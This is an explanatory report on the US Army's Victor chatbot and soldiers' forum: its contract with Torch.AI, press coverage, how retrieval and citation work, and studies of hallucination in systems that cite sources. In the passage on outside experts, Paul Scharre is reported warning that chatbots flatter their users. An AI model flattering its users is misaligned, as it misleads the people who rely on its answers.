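The Center for Army Lessons Learned gives a longer list of Quick-Fire's sources on its home page. They include observations from the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, the shared database that occasional users had found hard to search, along with course plans, lists of the tasks that soldiers and units must master, national strategy documents, articles from the Army's professional journals and data on units' readiness. According to Hillner, Quick-Fire also includes everything in the Center's publication archive. A soldier could therefore search several collections in one place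 a year before the Victor trial began. Hillner did not name the language model behind Quick-Fire or give figures on its cost, number of users or accuracy.

The Army planned two more phases. The first, due between January and March 2026, would add reports, after-action reviews and video from the combat training centers, including the observers' notes. Units could use these at home to improve their standard procedures before going to a training center. The Center's home page, which includes publications up to June 2026, does not list the training centers' material among Quick-Fire's sources. The Army may have missed its date, or the Center may not have updated the description.

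The same phase included a mobile app. Quick-Fire's existing mobile functions were not working in mid-2025, and Hillner wrote that a new app would serve commanders and senior leaders in dangerous and changing conditions. Victor's planners intend it for a wider audience.

Hillner also expected machine learning to find patterns in the reports and recommend solutions, and compared this with the systems that detect fraud or predict when a machine will break down. The comparison is optimistic because those systems can learn from known outcomes. A bank usually finds out which payments were fraudulent, and a mechanic finds out which part failed, but the Army has often not recorded whether a unit's fix worked, as GAO's auditors complained in 1995. Quick-Fire could detect that fifty units had reported the same radio problem, but it would need results from later exercises to determine which of their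 solutions to recommend.

In the last phase, due between July and September 2026, Quick-Fire would become the "lessons learned engine" of HAVOC. Hillner did not explain what HAVOC stands for. The data office at the Fort Leavenworth headquarters was developing it as a group of connected systems for combining, displaying and analyzing data and sending it to phones. Units would send in observations and receive new doctrine and analysis.

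HAVOC sounds a lot like Victor. The same headquarters runs both, each aims to connect separate stores of lessons and doctrine, and the Victor trial began in August 2026, in the middle of HAVOC's final phase. However, none of the published accounts of the two projects links them. The U.S. Army's August 2026 statement on Victor mentions the Center for Army Lessons Learned but neither Quick-Fire nor HAVOC, and Hillner does not mention Victor. Victor may have grown out of HAVOC, or it may draw on Quick-Fire as one of the systems it connects, which would fit the Army's promise to connect existing systems without replacing them. It is also possible that two teams at Fort Leavenworth were building overlapping tools, even though Victor is meant to reduce the number of places soldiers have to search.

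Other soldiers were using Vantage to build their own assistants. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a division exercise in which an AI assistant on the platform played the part of the corps, the headquarters above the division. The officer responsible for that role was not an expert in gathering intelligence or in coordinating aircraft and artillery, but the division's staff needed constant answers about both. The assistant drew on Army doctrine and the corps's original orders for the exercise, and according to the article, it gave the staff what they needed to plan. Trying this in an exercise is relatively safe, since the harm from a wrong answer is lost training time.

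### The doctrine writers' own tool

According to the U.S. Army, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate was still working with companies in February 2026 to build the AI tool planned for the Army's doctrine writers. The directorate, which is part of the same headquarters as Victor, expected the tool to help most at the schools for individual branches, which are often short of writers and time.

The directorate's staff had already made a smaller tool on Vantage that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples. Finding a battle to illustrate a difficult point about river crossings, for example, could once have taken a writer days. Richard Creed, its director, said that the language model tools under development could now reach databases the writers needed, and he called such access the basic measure of a tool's usefulness.

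The directorate also trained all its writers to use approved AI tools and planned to make one person in each division an expert who could help the others. Creed compared this to teaching every soldier first aid while giving each platoon a medic. The early gains were modest. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the two officers behind the plan, described giving an AI tool some initial thoughts and getting back three paragraphs, from which the writers kept one sentence that he thought was very good.

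McMahan also warned that models invent facts and confuse their sources. In one case, an AI tool wrote a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the subject. Creed's rule was that people must check every line a model produces. That is reasonable for doctrine writers, who know the manuals and have months to work on them. Soldiers who ask VictorBot about an unfamiliar subject, perhaps on a phone in the field, would be much less likely to notice that an answer came from an old edition.

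## The Victor contract and the WIRED report, January to April 2026

The Army signed a contract for Victor on 30 January 2026, about seven weeks after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. The contractor was Torch Research LLC of Leawood, Kansas, a small business that trades as Torch.AI. The Army committed $11,972,629 at once and can spend up to $43,930,459 over five years. These figures come from the Pentagon's list of new contracts, which ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2026) reproduced in early February. Most readers first learned of Victor two months later, when WIRED described it as a chatbot the Army was building for itself.

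### A contract with one bidder

The Victor contract's maximum is close to the $49 million ceiling on the Army's contract with Ask Sage. The price is fixed, so Torch bears the extra cost if the agreed work takes longer than planned. HigherGov's copy of the federal contract record, *W900KK26CA008* (2026), gives 29 January 2027 as the end of the first period. The Army will have to decide by then whether to continue and spend the remaining $32 million. Spread evenly over four more years, that would be about $8 million a year, two-thirds of the first year's cost. Connecting the databases and setting up the software might explain the higher cost of the first year, but the record doesn't break down the price.

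HigherGov also lists an estimated average of 47 full-time workers, compared with CamoGPT's team of eight. HigherGov seems to have calculated the 47 from the size of the contract, so it is an unreliable measure of how many people Torch has put on the project.

The record lists the award as "full and open competition" and shows that the Army received one bid. The term means that any qualified company could make an offer, and only Torch did. The Army therefore had no rival price or design to compare with Torch's. The record also classes the purchase as negotiated, so officials could still bargain.

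The contract's description begins with the label "Cso-far". CSO probably stands for commercial solutions opening, in which a military agency publishes a general call and companies respond with products or services they think would help. FAR is the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. The law behind such openings, cited in a different Army solicitation on HigherGov, lets the military buy innovative commercial products this way and treats the general call as a competitive procedure.

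Single bids are fairly common. The Pentagon's list gave the number of bids for 11 Army awards, and three of those awards, including Victor, had only one bid. One of the other two went to Lockheed Martin to maintain a weapon system, which few companies would be qualified to do. Many companies sell software like Victor, a searchable forum with a chatbot, so it is less clear why nobody else bid on it. The Army might have written its requirements around one product, set a short deadline, or failed to interest anyone else. BidPulsar's *VICTOR*, a copy of the public award notice, doesn't show which, because it has no description of the work and no attached documents.

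The contract record describes Victor as "software as a service", which the Pentagon's list misstates as "Software as a Solution". Under this arrangement, the customer pays for access to a program that the supplier keeps running and updated, as with a subscription e-mail service. The Army would supply the reports and the soldiers, and Torch would supply a working system. The public records don't state who owns the forum posts or in what form Torch would have to return them if the contract ended. The Army would need clear terms on both to avoid a repeat of NIPRGPT's closure.

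The funding also suggests a purchase more than a research project. The Army paid from its operation and maintenance budget, which covers running costs. In the same Pentagon list, the Navy used research and development money to hire AeroVironment for work on computer vision. HigherGov's record classes the Victor contract as custom programming but marks the software as commercially available, so Torch is probably adapting an existing product. A caption in the Army's August 2026 statement also describes the platform as "being configured" by the Combined Arms Command, though the Army opens the statement by saying it is "creating" Victor.

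### What Torch.AI sells

The company's legal name is Torch Research, and HigherGov's profile of it, *Torch.AI*, lists the same federal identification codes as the Victor contract. The company was founded in March 2017 and has fewer than 500 employees. It mainly prepares large, messy datasets for other software to use.

*Torch.AI Solutions for the Public Sector*, a sales page from the government software reseller Carahsoft, lists three products. Nexus connects to data where it is already stored, "without the need for overhauling current IT or replicating information". This approach closely matches the Army's plan for its existing databases. Prism extracts information from unstructured material, such as free-text reports, and puts it into a consistent form. Halo builds a knowledge graph, a map of people, places and things and the links between them.

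For Victor, Nexus could access an after-action review stored at a training center. Prism could pick out the unit, the date and the type of radio, even if the author had typed them all into one long paragraph. Halo could then link the review to other reports about the same radio, so that a soldier searching for one would find the rest. None of the product descriptions mentions a discussion forum or a chatbot, so Torch must have built those parts or got them elsewhere. The contract records don't name the language model behind VictorBot.

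Torch presents itself as faster than a traditional defense contractor. According to Carahsoft's *Unlocking Human Potential*, Torch pays for its own research, sells finished products and can turn an idea into a working system in weeks or months. The page quotes praise from unnamed defense officials, one of whom calls it "unheard of" to install a large software system on a Navy ship in five weeks. Anonymous praise in an advertisement is weak evidence, but work on Victor has moved quickly. The Army showed a reporter a prototype less than ten weeks after signing the contract and gave the system to its first users in August.

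Torch.AI had handled sensitive military data under earlier contracts, but the two described here did not require it to give soldiers correct written answers to questions about tactics. ExecutiveBiz's *Torch.AI to Provide Navy Office With AI, Data Infrastructure Services* reported that the company won a five-year Navy contract to improve the data systems of the service's Digital Warfare Office. The Pentagon also chose Nexus for the System for Insider Threat Hindrance, or SITH, a program that looks for people who might misuse their access to the department's systems, according to Boise State University's *Torch.AI wins Pentagon ‘insider threat’ cybersecurity contract*.

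### What the Army showed WIRED

WIRED published its article on 8 April 2026, and the people it interviewed included Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, a Georgetown University research center. CSET published a notice that repeats WIRED's headline, *The US Army Is Building Its Own Chatbot for Combat* (2026). The longest retelling, IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, quotes the officials at length but adds several mistakes.

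Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, showed WIRED a prototype. On its forum, which works much like Reddit, soldiers post questions or observations and other soldiers reply from their own experience. Miller argued that tying VictorBot's answers to these posts and other Army records would reduce the risk of errors.

He demonstrated the prototype with a question about configuring electromagnetic warfare systems for a particular mission. Without Victor, a soldier would have to find a specialist or search separate manuals, and might have to send a formal request up the chain of command. The example suits Victor because several units may have set up the same equipment in different places, and no single manual can cover every setup. Because officials chose the example themselves, it shows what the software is for but not how often its answers are right.

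The figure Miller gave WIRED, more than 500 repositories, is a poor measure of how much Victor holds, because a repository could be an archive with 100,000 reports or a folder with ten. The material from Iran was a late addition to the plan. The Army signed the contract four weeks before Operation Epic Fury began, so it must have wanted Victor for the lessons it already had.

Making the case for the project, Lt. Col. Jonathan Nielsen told WIRED that brigades repeat the same tactical mistakes from one deployment to the next because what they learn stays inside the unit. For example, a captain whose brigade has just worked out how to hide its command post may never meet the captain who needs to know how next year. Victor would give the second captain the first one's advice.

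The Army's history supports Nielsen's description of the problem better than his explanation. Many of the mistakes that GAO found units repeating in the 1990s were already on file, but staff lacked the time or training to find them. A chatbot could help such staff, since typing a question takes little time or skill. It would be much less useful to a brigade that knows its reconnaissance is poorly coordinated but lacks the training time to improve it.

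Nielsen also told WIRED that Victor would be "one of the only sources with access to authoritative Army information". This understates what CamoGPT and Quick-Fire could do, since both could already draw on doctrine. Victor's clearer advantage is its forum, where a soldier who gets a poor answer from the chatbot can ask other soldiers, and their replies can improve the chatbot's later answers. Quick-Fire accepted observations, but Hillner's account doesn't describe soldiers discussing them with each other.

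Nielsen expected that soldiers would eventually be able to upload images and video for Victor to analyze. A soldier who couldn't describe an unfamiliar antenna on a captured vehicle, for example, might photograph it and ask what it is for. IBTimes UK gave no date for this feature. Torch has some relevant technology, as Nexus can take in several kinds of data automatically, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Torch.AI Offers New Pre-Trained Data Processing Capabilities for Government Customers*, but interpreting a video correctly is much harder than taking it in.

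The outside experts were more cautious. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, warned about chatbots that flatter their users and about the security of AI agents. Kahn expected Victor to be most useful at first for administrative work.

### The vendor Miller would not name

Miller told WIRED that an outside company would run and fine-tune the AI models behind Victor. He declined to name the company, saying the contract had not yet been publicly announced. But the Pentagon had named both Torch Research and Victor in an entry in its contract list in early February. The Army posted a separate award notice on 26 February, nearly six weeks before WIRED's article, as HigherGov's *Victor* (2026) records.

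Miller probably gave the interview after both notices were public. According to IBTimes UK, he talked about data from Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February.

Torch is certainly a contractor for Victor. The contract has the project's name on it, the record lists the Combined Arms Command as the customer, and Torch is to do the work at Fort Leavenworth. Torch is probably also the company Miller meant, because a contract to provide Victor as a service would normally include running the models behind it. No public statement confirms this, and the Army's August announcement names no vendor.

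The main reason for doubt is Miller's explanation that the contract was still unannounced. If he was right, he must have meant another contract, perhaps with a company that specializes in language models. Torch's advertised products are mostly for preparing data, so it might well need such a partner. HigherGov's record shows no subcontractors, but officials last changed it on 10 February, and Torch could have hired one later. More simply, Miller may not have known about the notices, which appeared among dozens of unrelated contracts, or he may have been waiting for the Army to issue a press release.

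Whoever the vendor is, Miller's remark suggests that Victor combines retrieval with fine-tuning. It is also evidence that the Army is not creating a language model from scratch.

### How the story changed in the retelling

That idea spread anyway. AI Productivity's *US Army's VICTOR Chatbot Trains on Real Military Data for Combat Support* said that most organizations point a commercial chatbot at their documents, whereas the Army was training its own model. But connecting a chatbot to documents fairly describes much of what Miller showed WIRED.

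Comanse reported that the Army released CamoGPT two years before VictorBot, although IBTimes UK called VictorBot the Army's first chatbot for soldiers. Victor may be the Army's first chatbot joined to a soldiers' forum.

The same article also described Victor as built "entirely in-house", but a few lines later it reported that an outside vendor would run and fine-tune the models. It presented the in-house build as the Army's answer to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon had used Claude, through a system built by Palantir, to help plan operations in Iran, while Anthropic argued that its models should not be used to power autonomous weapons or surveil American citizens. The Army signed the Victor contract before the Iran campaign began, so it can't have ordered Victor in response to Claude's use there. Officials might have welcomed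 a tool that did not depend on Anthropic, but IBTimes UK quoted nobody who gave that as the reason for Victor.

IBTimes UK also repeatedly called Victor's data classified. Semafor referred only to "internal information", and CSET to "real military data and past combat experiences". Plenty of internal Army information isn't secret, and the Army wants Victor to work on ordinary phones, where soldiers would have trouble using a classified system. IBTimes UK reasoned that the data was too secret to put into an outside company's platform, but the Army's plan to extend Ask Sage's service to the secret network suggests otherwise.

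Other changes in the coverage made Victor sound closer to the fighting. Scharre had told WIRED that flattery could be particularly worrying in intelligence analysis, where an analyst might spend days on a question. Semafor's summary instead placed the danger in "a high-stakes combat situation". The Defense Post's *US Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* said that Victor would "push mission-critical intel straight to warfighters" and reply in real time. But the prototype answered soldiers' questions instead of sending them alerts, and a quick reply can still rely on an old report. Homeland Security Today's account has the same headline and similar wording, so the two should count as one source.

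WIRED's headline about a chatbot "for Combat" may have encouraged this. The Army does want Victor to help units prepare to fight, and Nielsen's repeated mistakes were tactical. But the users the Army later described included a squad leader in a motor pool, who is more likely to ask about a broken truck than an enemy position.

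## How a chatbot turns stored reports into an answer with sources

When a soldier asks VictorBot a question, software has to search a huge number of stored paragraphs for a few useful ones, give them to a language model, and track the source of each. The Army has not named the language model or explained how the search works.

Retrieval is now the default way for companies to build chatbots that answer from their own documents, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual steps, from preparing the files to showing the sources. Victor probably follows most of these steps, though its designers could have changed any of them.

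### Preparing the documents

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software collects files such as web pages, PDFs and tables, and converts them into clean text. It should also save each document's date, author and headings. Without dates, the later steps can't distinguish an after-action review of last month's events from one about events in 2009.

The Army has talked about connecting its existing databases and also about "ingesting" them, which suggests copying. If Victor copies everything into one index, it can compare all the material on the same scale, but it has to keep checking the originals for changes. If it sends each question to every database, it always gets the current version, but each database ranks results differently and the slowest one delays the answer. Victor could also leave the documents where they are and keep a central index that points to them, which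 would fit both descriptions.

Next, the software cuts each document into passages. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), the passages were 128 tokens long, or roughly 100 words, and neighboring passages shared 25 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate an instruction from its exception. Without it, one passage might end with "do not transmit on this setting" and the next begin with "unless the convoy has stopped".

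Tables are harder to split up than ordinary text because a number means little once software has separated it from its row and column. Army manuals often put settings and ranges in tables. Some newer systems keep each table whole and look up values with database commands.

Short passages have advantages over whole manuals for VictorBot, even though modern models can read much longer inputs. *ChunkRank* (2026) notes that the input limit rose from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 to 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, but that longer inputs still cost more to process. Short passages also make better citations, since a soldier can check a paragraph far more quickly than a 300-page manual.

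### Searching by meaning and by exact words

A separate AI model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers. It learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "my radio gets too hot" and "thermal shutdown of the transmitter" get similar lists even though the wording differs. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) used a small embedding model that produces 384 numbers for each text.

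The software turns the soldier's question into a list in the same way and compares it with the stored ones, usually by *cosine similarity*. It multiplies the first number in one list by the first in the other, does the same for every later pair, and adds up the results. It then divides the total by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

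similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) ÷ (length of q × length of d)

Here *q* is the question and *d* is the document passage. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score of 0 means they have nothing in common.

Search by meaning can confuse two radios whose model numbers differ by one digit, so many systems also search for exact words. Older methods of exact-word search give rare words more weight, using the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a store of 10,000 documents, a model number found in 10 of them counts about ten times as much as a word found in 5,000. A hybrid system runs both searches and combines the results.

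The software may also rewrite the question before searching. It can add synonyms, spell out acronyms, or split the question into two searches, for example when a soldier asks how to jam drones without jamming friendly radios. Some systems have a language model guess an answer and then look for passages that resemble the guess. These methods find more relevant material but also more irrelevant material. If the software expands "COP" to "combat outpost" when the soldier meant "common operational picture", the shared map at a headquarters, it would search for the wrong reports.

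Some systems also search a knowledge graph, like the ones that Torch.AI's Halo product builds. No public record shows whether Victor uses one.

### Writing the answer and attaching the sources

The first search is fast because the software has already converted the passages into numbers, but similarity is only a rough guide to relevance. Many systems therefore add *re-ranking*, in which a second model processes the question together with each passage on a shortlist from the first search, then puts those passages in a better order. Re-ranking every stored passage would take too long. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) reports that using both stages significantly improves search on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

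Only a few passages reach the language model that writes the answer. Sample code in *Agentic Large Language Models* finds 200 candidates and keeps eight. The system in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used five but saved the top 20 so that researchers could see which passages had narrowly missed selection. If Victor also kept eight, a soldier's report that matched the question well but ranked ninth would have no effect on the answer.

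The software then removes duplicates and puts the remaining passages in the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt can be as simple as the one in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which contained the question, five passages and an instruction to GPT-5 to answer from those passages. A prompt for soldiers should also tell the model to cite a source for each claim and to indicate when the passages don't contain the answer.

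There are two common ways to show sources. The simpler one is to list every passage the model received. This list is accurate, but it doesn't show which passage supports which sentence. The other way is to number the passages, have the model write a number after each claim, and turn the numbers into links. A soldier can check these citations more easily, but the model may attach the wrong number. Army officials have said that VictorBot cites its sources, but they haven't explained which method it uses.

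An answer can link to a real report and still be wrong. If the search finds the wrong passage, the model will "faithfully quote" it, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. For example, a soldier who asks about one radio could get an answer that cites a real report about a different one.

The system should also log each question, the passages it found and their versions. If a report in Victor proved dangerous, deleting it would protect only soldiers who asked later, but the log would let the Army find and warn those whose answers had already relied on it.

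### A worked example of ranking

Suppose a soldier asks how to set up a jammer in a town. In this invented example, each list has three numbers instead of hundreds. The first stands for setting up electronic equipment, the second for towns, and the third for vehicles. The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings.

The question is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A field report about using a jammer among buildings is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a manual passage on general jammer setup is (1, 0, 0), and a forum post about parking trucks in narrow streets is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Every list has a length of 1, so the software can skip the division. The field report's similarity to the question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0, or 0.96. The manual passage scores 0.80 and the parking post 0.36.

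Designers who want newer material to rank higher could halve each score for every 12 months of age. In this example, the field report is 24 months old, the manual passage is six months old, and the parking post went up today. The last column of the table shows a gentler method, which adds 70 percent of the similarity to 30 percent of a freshness score that starts at 1 and also halves every 12 months.

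| Passage | Similarity | Age | Similarity halved every 12 months | 70% similarity, 30% freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field report on jamming in a town | 0.96 | 24 months | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Manual passage on general setup | 0.80 | 6 months | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Forum post on parking trucks | 0.36 | New | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Halving moves both the manual and the parking post ahead of the field report. If the language model received only the top two passages, it would get general instructions and advice about trucks, but not the only report about jamming in towns. The gentler method keeps the parking post last, although the manual still narrowly ranks first.

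Whether the old field report should rank below the manual depends on its content. A two-year-old report that walls block signals is still accurate, but one that lists enemy frequencies may be out of date. If scores halved every ten years, the field report would score about 0.84 and the manual 0.77, which would put the field report first again.

Grofsky tested the weighted method on descriptions of software security flaws, measuring how often the newest relevant item appeared in the top ten results. Ranking by similarity alone never put it there, but adding freshness did 60 percent of the time. On a set of about 850,000 computer logon records, the method always failed with the default weight for freshness and always succeeded with an adjusted one. Grofsky's default half-life was 14 days, and he advises a longer one for stable technical documents.

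*Chronofy* (2026) found that simply favoring the newest material made results worse, and that the best rate for discounting older information depended on the subject. The rate was fast for political events and zero for stable medical diagnoses. Victor could likewise treat a report on enemy frequencies as going out of date sooner than one on how hills block radio waves. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) describes a case in which a cancer patient's old and new treatments match a doctor's question equally well. Discounting each kind of fact at its own rate lets the software rank the current treatment first.

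Doctrine needs a different rule because a manual stays in force until the Army replaces or withdraws it. Its age doesn't show whether it is current, so Victor needs data on the status of each edition. Search tools are poor at detecting outdated Documents on their own. In tests for *HoH* (2025), they returned outdated documents more than half the time, and these harmed the answers much more than off-topic passages did.

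### What fine-tuning adds

Alex Miller told WIRED that a company would fine-tune Victor's models. Fine-tuning could teach a model to answer in Army terms, put the warning before the instructions, keep answers short enough for a phone, and cite sources in a fixed format. It can also help a small model outperform a larger general one on a specialized task.

Training a model on facts is less suited to facts that change, because updating what the model has learned is expensive, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out. *From Style to Facts* (2025) found that fine-tuned models had much more trouble retaining new numerical facts than facts about categories or emotions. For soldiers, those numerical facts could include frequencies, ranges and battery life.

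The same study describes earlier research in which models that had learned "A is B" could not recall that "B is A". For example, a model might learn that a certain radio takes a certain battery, but be unable to name the radio when a soldier asks what the battery fits. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on new knowledge can make it more likely to invent facts.

Good test results after fine-tuning can also mislead. Developers often train a model on questions with answers, as the Army's analysts did for the last version of TRACLM. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that a higher score may then show only that the model has learned the answer format. The Victor team would need to test its models with facts missing from the training questions.

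Crespin (2026) notes in *KARLA* that retrieval doesn't fully replace a model's memory. If a soldier asks about a new drone and the reports don't mention its range, the model might give the range of an older drone from its training data. The answer would then mix sourced and unsourced claims. Fine-tuning can reduce this problem by teaching a model when to look things up. Crespin's method trains a model to request a value from a database whenever it is about to state a fact.

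### When a manual and a forum post disagree

A manual might tell soldiers to mount an antenna on the vehicle, while several forum posts recommend placing it 50 meters away. The search may return both. Unless the designers give the language model a rule for handling such conflicts, its answer will depend on patterns it learned in training.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources 13 openly available models favor when facts conflict. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, and attributed them to invented sources. Eleven of the models favored both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This suggests that a model would usually favor an Army manual over a sergeant's post.

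The pattern reversed when the researchers showed a social media user's claim twice and the government's once. All the models then favored the user's claim, even though both copies came from the same person. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. The test used tables and multiple-choice questions, so the effect might differ in size when a chatbot writes full answers from ordinary reports.

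Victor could easily create such repetition by accident. If three connected databases hold the same after-action review, the search may return three copies, and one unit's opinion could outweigh the manual. The software should merge these copies, but it should not merge reports from three battalions that independently found the same solution, because together they are stronger evidence than one report. The Navy made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when its system rejected new lessons that resembled old ones.

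Listing all three battalions beside a single merged passage might not be enough. When Schuster and colleagues combined two agreeing users in one table, the average shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favored the government. Victor's designers may therefore need to count independent reports in software and state the number in the answer.

The Army has not said how Victor handles conflicts between doctrine and soldiers' reports. Always favoring doctrine would be simple, and it makes sense for safety limits and the rules of engagement. It would work less well for practical techniques that a manual covers badly or not at all, and it could hide the disagreements that Reese wants Victor to show. For most questions, VictorBot could give the official instruction first, then describe what soldiers have reported doing differently, with dates and places.

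### Votes, rank and location

Reddit Answers, which writes answers from posts on Reddit, is a close civilian parallel to VictorBot. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) gave Reddit Answers 10,000 questions based on real posts about subjects such as money, health and work, and asked each question three times. They compared the comments it used with those it left out.

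The system strongly favored comments that were already prominent and those that replied directly to the original post. On Victor, the same preference could lead the chatbot to use a popular post that recommends a fix and miss a reply further down warning that the fix damages the newer antenna. The software could prevent this by fetching the replies along with any post it selects.

Reddit Answers also favored formal, directive comments over personal experience, and it removed much of the remaining first-person language when it rewrote them. A soldier might write, "I put a wet T-shirt on ours and it worked that afternoon." VictorBot could turn this into "cool the antenna with a wet cloth", which sounds like an established procedure. Keeping the soldier's own words, or stating that one unit tried it once, would give readers a better idea of the evidence for the advice.

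Asking the same question again often produced different sources. Two attempts used identical sources only 42 percent of the time for questions from large communities and 25 percent for questions from smaller ones. When the sources matched, the answers were usually almost the same, so most of the variation came from the search. A system that behaved this way could give two lieutenants different advice for the same patrol.

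Questions from small communities also got about two-thirds of their sources from larger ones. The Army's small specialties could have the same problem. Divers, for example, might get answers based mostly on what infantry soldiers wrote.

Votes can help a system find useful posts, but they measure popularity as well as quality. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes earlier research on a forum for programmers, where high scores, author reputations and "accepted answer" marks led some users to adopt insecure code. People also tended to vote for an accepted answer over equally good alternatives. Victor could give more weight to votes from soldiers who have tried a technique and reported the result.

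Military rank is also an unreliable guide. A sergeant who repaired the radio last week may know more about it than a colonel does. The author's specialty and experience with the equipment would usually be more relevant. Most of the language models that Schuster and colleagues tested slightly favored people with academic titles. Models might treat military titles the same way, so it might be sensible to hide ranks from them.

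The Army's planned soldier profiles could affect the search in two ways. They could act as a strict filter, showing a soldier in Alaska only material labeled for Alaska or the Arctic. This would remove much irrelevant advice, but also any useful report that nobody had labeled. It could also hide reports of a new kind of drone attack in Ukraine until the same drone reached Alaska. Alternatively, the profiles could raise the scores of local reports while keeping the rest in the search. This seems safer, provided the answer states where each lesson came from.

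### Pictures and video

Nielsen plans to eventually let soldiers upload images, and Victor would need a way to search with them. Some embedding models turn pictures and text into lists of numbers that software can compare directly. A soldier could then use a photograph of an antenna to find similar photographs, diagrams and written descriptions. Parts that look alike may work differently, so VictorBot should show the matching picture and prompt the soldier to compare details such as connectors and markings.

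Video can record things that people leave out of written reports, such as the order in which a mechanic loosens bolts. Software can transcribe the speech, divide the recording into short segments and link an answer to the right moment. A transcript alone would miss a silent demonstration, so the system would also have to analyze the images. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to aid in vehicle repairs* (2025) described a related Army project that was feeding hundreds of hours of video into a language model to improve maintenance of the infantry squad vehicle.

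### Without a network connection

The Army wants Victor to work mainly on phones and to serve commanders in the field, where connections may be slow or unavailable. A phone that sends a question transmits a signal the enemy might detect. If the search and the language model run only on distant servers, a soldier without a connection gets no answer. The Army has not said whether Victor will have an offline mode.

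In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), Col. Chris Anderson contrasted the nearly unlimited storage and computing power at high-level headquarters with conditions "down at the foxhole". He was talking about command software, but Victor's users would face the same limits.

The search index would fit fairly easily on a phone. With 384 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, a million passages would need about 770 megabytes, plus a similar amount for the text. The language model is harder to fit. EdgeRunner 20B, the military model designed for local devices, has about 20 billion internal numbers (the "20B" in its name). Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 10 gigabytes, which would fit more easily on a good laptop than on most phones.

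Without a connection, a phone could run a smaller model, or search its stored passages and show them without writing an answer. Showing only passages would be less convenient, but a soldier could still read the relevant page of a manual. Either way, the phone would have only what it had already downloaded. It might keep showing a report that the Army had since withdrawn, so each offline result should display the date of the last update.

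## How often answers with sources are still wrong

Alex Miller told WIRED that VictorBot would make fewer errors because it ties its answers to soldiers' posts and Army records. Tests of similar systems show that models are much more accurate when they can search for an answer, but that an answer with a source attached can still be wrong.

The best evidence for Miller's view comes from a study of news questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from each day's BBC reports in six languages, so the chatbots had to look up most of the answers. The average score was 88 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at almost 96 percent. When the researchers switched off web search for the American and Canadian questions,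 accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, went from fewer than one mistake in every 25 questions to about 12 in every 25.

How often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 included a link in 98 percent of its responses and got 85 percent of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 85 percent and got 94 percent right. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a weak connection between citing sources and accuracy.

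### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Like VictorBot, legal research tools answer professionals' questions from a large store of documents, some of which no longer apply. LexisNexis, which makes one such tool, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". "Hallucination" is the common term for a false statement by a model.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products in the spring of 2024. The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test to show that they had not picked the ones the products got wrong. Seventy of the questions concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. A second grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85 percent of the grades in a sample of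 48.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They called an answer incomplete if the product refused to respond or gave no source for its main points.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

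All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a search tool, which again supports Miller. But Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally safe in the last column only because Ask Practical Law AI answered so few questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. If the Army ever publishes an error rate for VictorBot, readers will learn little from it unless they also know how many questions the chatbot declined.

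LexisNexis could still defend its advertisement in a narrow sense, because the links led to real cases. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so lawyers may have seen fewer errors in everyday use.

### Four ways to go wrong

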